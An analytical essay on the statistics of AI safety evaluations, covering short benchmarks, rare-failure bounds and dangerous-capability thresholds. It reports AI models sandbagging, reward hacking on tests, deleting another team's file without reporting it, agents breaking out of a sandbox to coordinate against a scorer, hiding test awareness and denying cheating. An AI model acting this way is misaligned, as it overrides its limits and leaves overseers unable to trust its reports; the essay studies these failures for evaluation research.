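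*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models that had been told to underperform, and found that they favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), one of these models, Llama-3-8B, chose option E or F for 58 per cent of its answers. A model that picks answers by position scores near chance if the right answers are spread evenly across the positions, so the test designed for people would miss it.

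However, an evaluator who counted how often the model chose each option would notice the pattern at once. Person-fit statistics might also reveal it, since a model that ignores the questions will get easy and hard ones right equally often. Larger models may be better at faking a plausible low score, so these results are mainly a warning against relying on the human method.

### Models stronger than the pool

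The most serious objection to short calibrated tests is that the model an evaluator most wants to test is often better than any model in the pool. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways to estimate a model's full score from 50 items, using 19 benchmarks of capability. They first calibrated the methods on a random selection of models. They then calibrated them on the weaker half of the models and tested them on the best 30 per cent. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods:

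| Method | New models resemble the pool | New models are stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Item response theory with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Average on random items, with a correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression learns from the pool how results on the 50 items relate to the full score. It does very well with models like those in the pool, but if the pool contains only weak models, it has no data on how strong models answer. Using more items hardly helps. With 200 items, the regression was still wrong by 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain average. Regressions tend to pull unusual cases towards the average of their training data, so in a dangerous-capability evaluation this error would probably make a strong model look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is.

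The method in the last row, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), uses the pool more cautiously. Suppose a new model gets 80 per cent on 50 random items from a benchmark of 1,000. A program uses the pool's results to predict the new model's, and expects 85 per cent on these 50 items but only 82 per cent on the other 950. This suggests that the sample was slightly too easy, so the estimate becomes 80 + 0.95 × (82 − 85), or about 77 per cent. If the pool's results don't help predict the new model's, the predictions will be about the same for both sets of items and the estimate will stay close to 80. The method keeps the protection of a random sample, but its gains are small. With stronger models and 200 items, it was no more accurate than the plain average to one decimal place.

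Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found much the same on seven benchmarks, even though they were promoting their own method. Their method was the most accurate for models like those in the pool, with a typical error of 1.9 points. When they calibrated it on the weaker half of the models and tested it on the best 30 per cent, the error rose to 11.4 points, compared with 3.8 for a random sample. Only AIPW did better than the random sample, though item response theory came close, with an error of 4.3 points.

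Leaving out half of the models may create a larger gap than evaluators face in practice. But when Bowyer and colleagues calibrated on the bottom 70 per cent, which leaves no gap between the pool and the models tested, their method's error was still 8.6 points. In contrast, leaving out a whole family of models, such as Google's, barely changed the error if the rest of the pool covered the same range of ability. These methods are evidently much more accurate for models from an unfamiliar developer than for models at an unfamiliar level of ability.

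Evidence about whole benchmarks is somewhat more encouraging. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks. For each of 27 newly released models, they used only scores from before its release, plus five of its own, to predict how it would do on other benchmarks. Half of the predictions were within 4.8 points. So new models usually fit existing patterns, at least in the capabilities that companies report. But five full benchmark scores provide much more information than ten items, and the other half of the predictions had larger errors, which could matter a great deal near a safety threshold.

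It isn't clear how badly adaptive safety tests would do on stronger models. The studies of extrapolation did not use adaptive selection or safety benchmarks. Both studies of adaptive safety tests chose their test models at random from the same pool as their calibration models. Item response theory lost less accuracy than most methods, which is a good sign. But the pools are already dated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' 192 models include no Anthropic model later than the 4.5 generation and none of OpenAI's full-size GPT-5 models.

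An adaptive test may also run out of useful items for a strong new model, because once a model passes nearly every item, the remaining ones are little help in measuring how much safer it is than another model. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models already responded safely to more than 95 per cent of the items.

A model being considered for release is usually more capable than its predecessors, so evaluators most need accurate results for such models. They have less need to predict the scores of older models, which they can look up. Short calibrated tests are much better suited to checking many versions of one model during training, or checking whether a small update has changed its behaviour, than to informing release decisions. A developer can run ten items every day and save the full benchmark for the final version.

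### Reproducing a benchmark and predicting behaviour

All of these studies judge a short test by how well it reproduces the full benchmark, so even a perfect short test measures safety no better than the full benchmark does. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds that the link between benchmark scores and real harm often depends on unjustified assumptions.

Sometimes even the full test's score is a misleading measure of what the test is meant to assess. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines R-Judge, which asks models whether records of AI agents' behaviour are safe or unsafe. About 53 per cent are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested. A short version that reproduced the R-Judge ranking perfectly would also place this useless program above those five models.

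*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared six models answering directly with the same models running inside software that divides up their work. The software's effect on safety scores varied between benchmarks, and this explained 1.5 per cent of the variation in results. The models also differed in which benchmarks they did well on, and this explained 1.9 per cent. Both figures are small, but they suggest that an item calibrated on direct answers may work differently when the same model is part of a larger system.

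Calibration also removes some of the items that could reveal a new fault. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped items on which every model behaved the same, and Spagliardi and colleagues dropped those on which models hardly differed. This makes sense for ranking the models in the pool, because an item that every model passes can't distinguish between them. But if a new model were the first to help with a request that every earlier model had refused, that would matter more to an evaluator than a small change in rank. An adaptive test would not include that request, and ten items would be far too few to catch rare behaviour anyway.

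Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not claim that their short tests predict how models behave in use. Each item requires a single written response of limited length. None gives a model access to the real internet and a network to explore, as AISI's hacking exercise did, so even exact scores on all eight benchmarks might not have helped anyone predict what Mythos 5 did in that exercise.

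## What a small sample says about rare harmful behaviour

People often judge one another's honesty from a few occasions. An employer who has seen someone return a lost wallet, admit to an expensive mistake and turn down a bribe will probably trust her with the keys to the safe. Many alignment evaluations rely on the same inference about character. If a model behaves well in several tempting situations, evaluators conclude that it will probably resist other temptations too.

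This inference is unreliable even for people. In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. A child's behaviour on one test correlated with her behaviour on another at only about 0.2. But if single tests correlate at 0.2, a total over nine tests should correlate with a total over nine others at 9 × 0.2 / (1 + 8 × 0.2), or about 0.69. So a varied set of tests can show fairly well how honest a child is overall, but not what she will do in one particular situation.

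According to the Anthropic alignment team's web page, *Alignment*, the company tests whether its models stay honest and harmless "under a broad range of circumstances". The team also tries to give Claude an ideal "persona". If training produces a stable character, a model's responses to a few temptations could reveal a lot about that character. Cawley (2026) applies this inference to bad behaviour in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

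Suppose one model is broadly dishonest and cheats in half of all situations where it could gain by cheating, while another cheats only in one unusual kind, which makes up 1 per cent of them. If an evaluator tests ten of these situations at random, the broadly dishonest model has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing them all, and the other has about a 90 per cent chance. Ten clean results are therefore strong evidence that a model is not broadly dishonest, but they do almost nothing to rule out a narrow fault.

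To conclude that a model is honest, an evaluator also needs a reason to think that it has no narrow faults, or a good idea of where to look for them. Employers know from long experience some of what leads people to steal, such as debt, resentment and loyalty to friends, and they can ask about it. Evaluators know much less about what leads a model to misbehave.

### What a clean result rules out

Evaluators can avoid theories of character altogether and rely on sampling. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each query, the probability that n independent queries all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives

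p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean trials, p, the upper bound on the rate of harmful behaviour, is about 1 per cent. Here, 95 per cent confidence means that if the true rate were higher than p, fewer than one in twenty tests of 300 trials would come out clean. The probability that the true rate is below 1 per cent also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test, so it is not necessarily 95 per cent.

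A bound of 1 per cent is of little use for rare behaviour. The table shows how much more testing an evaluator would need to catch something that happens once in 100,000 queries:

| Clean independent trials | Rates ruled out with 95% confidence | Chance that the test catches a 1-in-100,000 behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | above 1% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% | 3% |
| 30,000 | above 0.01% | 26% |
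| 300,000 | above 0.001% | 95% |

The 300-trial test would almost certainly miss this behaviour, even though it would occur about ten times in every million queries. Popular models answer billions of queries a day, so it could happen tens of thousands of times daily. That rate would be acceptable for rude answers, but not for attacks on real computer networks.

The bound also applies only to queries from the same source as the sample. Finding no misbehaviour in three hundred conversations from a chatbot's records would not give a bound on how often the same model misbehaves when it works alone for hours on a company's servers.

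### Many runs of a few scenarios

Realistic tasks for agents are expensive to build, so evaluators tend to write a few and run each one many times. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes one such test, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios belong to 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

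Among the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8 per cent. Gemini's result is good evidence of a broad tendency. The rate in any one scenario cannot exceed 100 per cent, so Gemini must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to reach that average. Astra's result is harder to interpret. Astra could have cheated occasionally in many scenarios, or in 20 per cent of its runs of a single scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, it would cheat far more often on work resembling that scenario than the published rate suggests.

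Repeated runs of one scenario are not independent trials, because whatever makes a model cheat in one run is usually still there in the next. Statisticians measure this with the correlation ρ between two runs of the same scenario. If there are N runs in total, with m runs of each scenario, they are worth about N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For a test with 300 clean runs, made up of 25 scenarios run 12 times each, this gives:

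| Correlation between runs of a scenario | Equivalent independent trials | Rates ruled out by a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | above 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 94 | above 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 46 | above 6.3% |
| 1 | 25 | above 11.3% |

If a test finds no failures, the evaluator can't tell whether failures cluster, and so can't tell which row applies. The last row is the cautious choice. Even that choice assumes that the 25 scenarios are a random sample of the situations that matter, whereas Gray Swan's researchers wrote their scenarios.

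When a model does cheat, the clustering makes its estimated cheating rate less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average rate of 4.1 per cent, and Faisal gives an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. Extra runs of the same scenarios cannot replace more scenarios, but they are still useful, because a single run of AISI's hacking exercise would probably have shown nothing wrong with Mythos 5.

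Tests of similar cheating can also produce very different rates. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks with three sets of instructions and checked the 1,518 transcripts for cheating, such as looking up a published solution. With the basic instructions, 37.1 per cent of passes involved cheating. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the time, so about 15 per cent of all runs were passes that involved cheating. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3 per cent of records from a hacking benchmark. In Kouremetis's tests, stricter instructions reduced the overall rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent but increased it for four models.

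AISI found rates between these extremes when it tested five models on its own hacking tasks. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, gives rates from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. Some of these differences come from the choice of models. But changing only the instructions, with the same models and tasks, altered the rate enough to show that cheating depends on the set-up as well as the model.

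### Forecasting from near misses

Some researchers try to learn more from a small sample by looking at how likely each query was to produce harmful behaviour. A model's answers to the same query can vary, so a request that it refuses 9,999 times may succeed on the next attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability, p. Even if no answer in a test was harmful, these probabilities may show that one query had a 1 in 50 chance of producing a harmful answer and the rest had almost none.

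Jones and colleagues forecast how high the worst elicitation probability will be among many more queries than they tested. They first convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which stretches out the differences between small probabilities. According to extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, the highest values in large samples tend towards one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the one called Gumbel. The score that only one query in n exceeds then satisfies

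log(1/n) = aψ + b

They estimate a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation, extend the line to a larger n, and convert the score back into a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)). In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the worst probability by a constant factor. Here is an invented example in which that factor is 0.75:

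| Worst query in | Probability of the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2,400 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 340 | forecast |

An evaluator who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

To test the Gumbel method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for help with each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these requests and compared them with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all of the scores, had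 an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the Gumbel method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they would lead a developer to release a model that is less safe than it seems.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses answers that give the same help in other words. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 whole answers to each query and searched them for a key word. In 75 per cent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

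They also forecast misaligned choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions from imaginary businesses. When the bad option was never the more likely one in the evaluation, forecasts of its highest probability were off by 0.14 on average. This accuracy is useful, but the model was only choosing between written options. AISI's questioning of Mythos 5 showed how far a model's answers about an attack can differ from what it does.

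All these forecasts assume that the evaluation and the real queries come from the same source, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. They also assume that the ten highest scores already show the shape of the tail. If one query in 50,000 contains an odd phrase that makes the model misbehave 90 per cent of the time, a sample of 1,000 queries has only a 2 per cent chance of including that phrase. Without it, the ten highest scores come from ordinary queries, and the forecast based on the line through them omits the failures the phrase would cause. So the method can predict that a known kind of failure will get worse with scale, but it can't detect a strange fault that leaves no trace in the sample.

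### Estimating very small probabilities

Jones and colleagues' method needs accurate elicitation probabilities, which take a lot of computation to measure when they are small. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much ordinary tests miss and how to measure these rare risks with less computation. They put 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most probable answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. It also looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B when each request had only a few answers, but less safe once each had 1,000. A test that samples only a few answers per request can therefore be wrong about which of two models is safer, as well as about how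 often each responds harmfully.

Their cheaper method is importance sampling, which engineers use to study rare failures in bridges and networks. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word. They sample k answers from the unsafe version and calculate

(1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the original model would write that answer, and q is the probability that the unsafe version would. Suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those answers. The original's probability of a harmful answer is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Someone who sampled 500 answers from the original would have only a 5 per cent chance of seeing a harmful one.

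Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request and found that they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The reduction was similar for flattery and made-up facts in answers to harmless questions. They also found that rewording a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate probability for one wording may be a poor estimate for another.

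To get from single requests to a whole deployment, they use the formula

P(worst risk among n queries > τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

where F(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is at most τ. If 99.9 per cent of queries have a risk below 10 per cent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 queries exceeds that is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. The predictions were accurate, but on an easy test. Angell and colleagues divided 7,725 rewordings at random into two groups and used one to predict the other. Since all the rewordings came from the same 309 requests, nearly every "unseen" query had close relatives in the first group. And if no evaluated query exceeds τ, the observed share is 100 per cent, and the formula gives a risk of zero however many queries follow. An evaluator would then need a fitted curve like the one Jones and colleagues use.

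Importance sampling can miss strange errors. Its estimates are right on average only if the unsafe version can write every harmful answer that the original can. If the unsafe version almost never produces some kind of harm, nearly every estimate will leave that kind out and be too low. Angell and colleagues built their unsafe versions from examples of harm that people already recognise, and used an AI judge to decide which answers counted as harmful. The unsafe versions might not produce unfamiliar kinds of harm, and the judge might not recognise them. The method also requires access to the model's internals. Angell and colleagues have tried it only on single answers from models that do not reason before answering, although they describe how to extend it.

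### Agents that see others cheat

These forecasts fail if behaviour changes with circumstances that the test leaves out. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied one such circumstance, the presence of other agents. In the experiment, AI agents received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test.

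When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. When they could see a shared record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4 per cent cheated. An evaluator who tested the model only on its own would have found the cheating, but would have underestimated its rate among agents who saw an accepted cheat by more than a factor of ten.

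Even a single sentence made a large difference. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, although their instructions still prohibited it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejections. In one experiment with a cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected. One warning reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2.

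Vaid's experiments, which used 20,111 agents, show that even a large number of runs on one task can be a poor guide to behaviour on another. He built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. On one programming problem, the share of agents that cheated rose to 30 per cent when the honest agents gave no warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. If those trials had been independent, they would have ruled out cheating rates above 0.1 per cent.

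This failure is fairly human, since people also break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. Vaid bases his predictions on psychological research about people, but he did not test any, so it isn't clear whether models are more easily influenced than people are. Another possible explanation for his results is that the record showed agents how to pass a test that honest code kept failing. That would explain why so many agents copied cheats that had been rejected, but not why one sentence about acceptance had such a large effect on agents with an empty record.

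Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking benchmark broke out of their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Nobody ran the same test without the messages for comparison, so the incident doesn't show that the agents caused one another to misbehave. But testing one agent at a time could not have revealed how they would use a bulletin board.

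### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently because it believes it is being tested. In the audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's tools found that this belief affected 43 per cent of runs. If the same share were affected in a 300-run test that found no harmful behaviour, only 171 runs would be evidence about ordinary behaviour. Even if those runs were independent, they would rule out only rates above 1.7 per cent.

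That calculation is probably too generous, because the affected runs are unlikely to be a random selection. A scenario that offers a dramatic chance to do harm may well look more like a test than a dull one does. The remaining runs would then contain less temptation, and a clean record on them would be weak evidence of how the model handles serious temptations in real use. Forecasting has the same problem, because it assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source. That assumption fails if the model can tell them apart, even if the evaluator copied every query from real users.

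Evaluators can't rely on a model's output to show whether it suspects it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activations into text. One language model describes the activations, and another tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. The researchers train both to make the reconstruction as close as possible, so the description has to contain real information about the activations. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the tool found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these cases by other methods.

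Models' own reports of their cheating are equally unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models in AISI's hacking tests would not admit to cheating when asked. Reading the models' written reasoning did not catch all of the cheating. Catching it this way may get harder. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

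### Whether trained dispositions generalise

Developers can reasonably reply that they train each model to behave consistently across many situations, rather than picking one at random from every possible pattern of behaviour. Such training often carries over to situations it did not include. If it does, narrow faults should be fairly uncommon, and good behaviour in 25 varied scenarios is better evidence than 25 draws from an unknown source would be.

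There is good evidence that *bad* dispositions carry over to new situations. Faisal describes Anthropic research published in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. This supports inferring larger problems from small-scale cheating. It also makes it plausible that good dispositions carry over, but does not show how completely. Training could make a model honest in nearly all situations and still leave it dishonest in one that the training didn't cover.

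Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, but it cheated in 4.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs. In Vaid's experiments, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. The same temptation led most agents from several other models to cheat. Its training evidently gave it a strong general tendency not to cheat, but that tendency did not hold in every setting.

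Good behaviour on one kind of safety test also doesn't guarantee good behaviour on another. The seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's cheating test were all from OpenAI or Anthropic. But Google's newest models, which cheated more, were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in what the models read. An evaluator who treated the cheating rate as a measure of general trustworthiness would have made a poor choice of model for an agent that reads strangers' emails.

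Evidence from inside a model could strengthen the case for a general disposition by showing why the model behaved well. An agent that left a test alone because it took the rule seriously will probably follow the rule elsewhere, while one that suspected a trap may not. Vaid tried something like this with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, training a probe (a simple program that reads activations) to detect when the model had been told that cheating was permitted. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, which suggests that the model treated acceptance partly as permission. If so, evaluators could look for misbehaviour wherever a model might see signs of permission, much as a teacher who has identified a subtraction bug knows which problems will expose it.

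The evidence is still limited. Agents that were shown the same cheat without a label scored 0.35, and the margins of error overlap. Llama-3.1-8B is also much weaker than the models in the main experiments. Reading activations does not enlarge the sample either. If none of the scenarios in a test would trigger a fault, the activations may not show anything unusual.

Monitoring real use avoids that problem, because the sample consists of the situations the evaluator cares about. Lindsey says Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to explain models completely, partly so that it can catch misbehaviour as it happens, in training and in use. The team does not yet consider its tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. To catch rare misbehaviour, they would have to be very accurate. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 queries and a monitor wrongly flags one harmless query in 1,000, the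 monitor will raise about 100 false alarms for every real incident. People could check the thousand or so flags from a million queries, but a billion queries would produce about a million flags.

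## Human yardsticks in dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation usually asks whether a model could do work that now takes a skilled person. Evaluators can't have a model build a real weapon, so they give it safer tasks and interpret the results using what they know about people. A person who does well on an expert examination can usually do some of the practical work too. A task that takes people longer is usually harder, and a person who fails an easy task will rarely succeed at a much harder one. Evaluators rely on all three patterns, but none of them necessarily holds for language models.

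### Where the tests rely on human patterns

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on virology questions that include images. The model scored 58 per cent, while experts averaged 22.1 per cent. Anthropic treats any score at or above the expert average as notable. It uses the result to help judge whether the model has crossed its CB-1 threshold, which covers models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make a known chemical or biological weapon. Based on this and other tests, Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed CB-1 and kept the safeguards it uses for such models.

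METR, a research non-profit, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model is expected to complete half the time. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they are relevant to Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model would cross that threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically sped up AI progress. METR also tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic's assessment of that risk.

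The CB-2 threshold, for models that could replace world-leading specialists, relies partly on easier tasks that stand in for harder ones. In one, the model receives RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones that should score higher. Anthropic calls the test a "necessary but insufficient" early indicator of the ability to design new biological sequences. If so, a model that fails lacks the ability, but one that passes may still lack it.

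### Ruling out a hard task with an easy one

In the 1940s, the social scientist Louis Guttman described the ideal case for this inference. On a Guttman scale, anyone who passes an item also passes every easier one, so anyone who fails an item fails every harder one. Five items can produce 2⁵ = 32 patterns of passes and failures, but only six fit the scale, one for each possible score from zero to five.

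Suppose someone wants to build a wooden boat. The five planning steps, from easiest to hardest for people, are choosing a published design, working out how much timber to buy, drawing a cutting plan, adapting the design to a longer hull, and calculating whether the longer hull will be stable. A model chooses a sensible design but orders ten times too much timber.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
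|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known result | Pass | Fail | ? | ? | ? |
| If the model shares the human order | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| One possibility if it doesn't | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The model fails step 2 in 16 of the 32 patterns. Only two of those 16 fit the human scale, and the model fails step 5 in both. If the model doesn't share the human order, all 16 are possible, and it passes step 5 in eight of them.

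A failure at step 2 prevents the boat from being finished only if the model works alone. Evaluators sometimes overlook this when they argue that the failure is also reassuring because nobody can finish the boat without timber. If the model has a 10 per cent chance of getting step 2 right and a 90 per cent chance at each of the other steps, it will complete all five about 7 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.9⁴). If a person with a calculator gets step 2 right for it, the success rate rises to about 66 per cent (0.9⁴). A test of the model alone would underestimate their joint success rate by a factor of ten.

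Real models share the human order of difficulty to some extent, but a single model can depart from it. GPT-5.2, for example, always failed the drone question but did better than the students on a question that was harder for them.

The rule-out for Mythos 5.1 no longer depends on the RNA task. The model's average design score was higher than those of three quarters of the 57 people who had taken the test, and its predictions did better still. Anthropic relied instead on weaknesses that experts noticed, including a lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgement and unrealistic laboratory plans. Whether these rule out CB-2 depends on who could make up for them. The threshold concerns a well-resourced team, which could easily hire someone to catch scaling errors. The team might not be able to find someone with the strategic judgement of a leading specialist, since the threshold exists because such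 people are scarce. Poor judgement is therefore a much stronger reason to rule out CB-2 than scaling errors are.

An Anthropic exercise weakens even the stronger argument. Five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Five teams are too few to show that generalists with a model can replace specialists, but the exercise does show that a team using a model doesn't necessarily share the model's weaknesses.

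### What a pass and a failure are worth

How much a test result should change an evaluator's mind depends on how often models with and without the dangerous ability would pass. Suppose that half of all models can give someone real practical help. These models pass a written examination 95 per cent of the time, but models that can't help still pass 60 per cent of the time because they have read the same textbooks. On a realistic practical task, models that can't help pass only 2 per cent of the time. Suppose also that a weak set-up makes models fail 30 per cent of tests regardless of their ability.

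| Test | Chance that the model could help, after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Examination, good set-up | 61% | 11% |
| Examination, weak set-up | 61% | 37% |
| Practical task, good set-up | 98% | 5% |
| Practical task, weak set-up | 98% | 25% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Passing a realistic task is nearly enough to show that a model has a capability, while passing an exam is only mild evidence. A weak set-up doesn't affect how strong the evidence from a pass is, but it can make a failure much weaker evidence. So a developer that wants to rule out a capability has to show that its set-up was good enough for the model to display it.

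METR tries to do this by first running each model on a small set of practice tasks, where its staff choose suitable software tools and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each real task, and check whether it cheated and whether it had enough budget to finish.

*Review of the CB risk determination*, a post on LessWrong, questions whether Mythos 5.1 had a fair chance on the RNA task. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (units of text), which would cost about $50. The post estimates that people had two to ten times the model's resources. Cost is a poor measure of whether a model had enough resources for the task, but the post also asks Anthropic to publish scores for larger budgets, which would settle the question.

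Anthropic has already published something close to this. In another version of the task, it gave models eight graded reports from earlier attempts, twice as many tokens and 24 hours of tool use. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. The reports would have helped too, so the extra budget may not have caused the improvement, but a determined team could also learn from earlier attempts. The ordinary score therefore probably underestimates what such a team could get out of the model. Even so, the reviewers agree that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2.

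A model may also fail on purpose, and the tests that catch people doing this don't work reliably on models. Better prompts and tools would not fix that problem.

Ruling out dangerous capabilities has become harder as models improve. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called its decision on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. *Section 2*, a summary of part of an earlier Anthropic system card, describes a policy adopted in February 2026 that puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall risk. This approach is more honest when the evidence is mixed, but outsiders have a harder time telling what result would have changed the decision.

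### High examination scores and little practical help

Evaluators can also overestimate how dangerous a model is from its examination score. A virologist who scored 58 per cent when her colleagues averaged 22 would be exceptional, and she would almost certainly be good in a laboratory too, because people learn in laboratories much of what the examination tests. A model has learned it from text, so the same score is weaker evidence of laboratory skill.

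The best way to test whether such a model helps people is to compare people who use it with people who don't. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent several weeks on laboratory tasks, using either language models or only the internet. About 5 per cent of the group with models completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance. At the time, leading models were already scoring about twice the experts' average on the virology examination.

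The trial doesn't show that the models were useless, because the group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and when so few people finish, even a large relative improvement is hard to detect. But a prediction from the examination that novices with a model would perform like experts would have been badly wrong.

Newer models help more, at least with written protocols. Anthropic ran a trial for its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview in which participants wrote virology protocols and graders counted critical failures. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a wiki summary of the card, reports that participants with that model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.5 for those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.6 for those with only the internet. The drop of more than 60 per cent from the internet-only group is large. But four critical failures could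 still ruin a project, and averages don't show how many participants had none, which matters more for safety. The results also can't be compared directly with those of the 2025 trial, because a written protocol leaves out the laboratory work.

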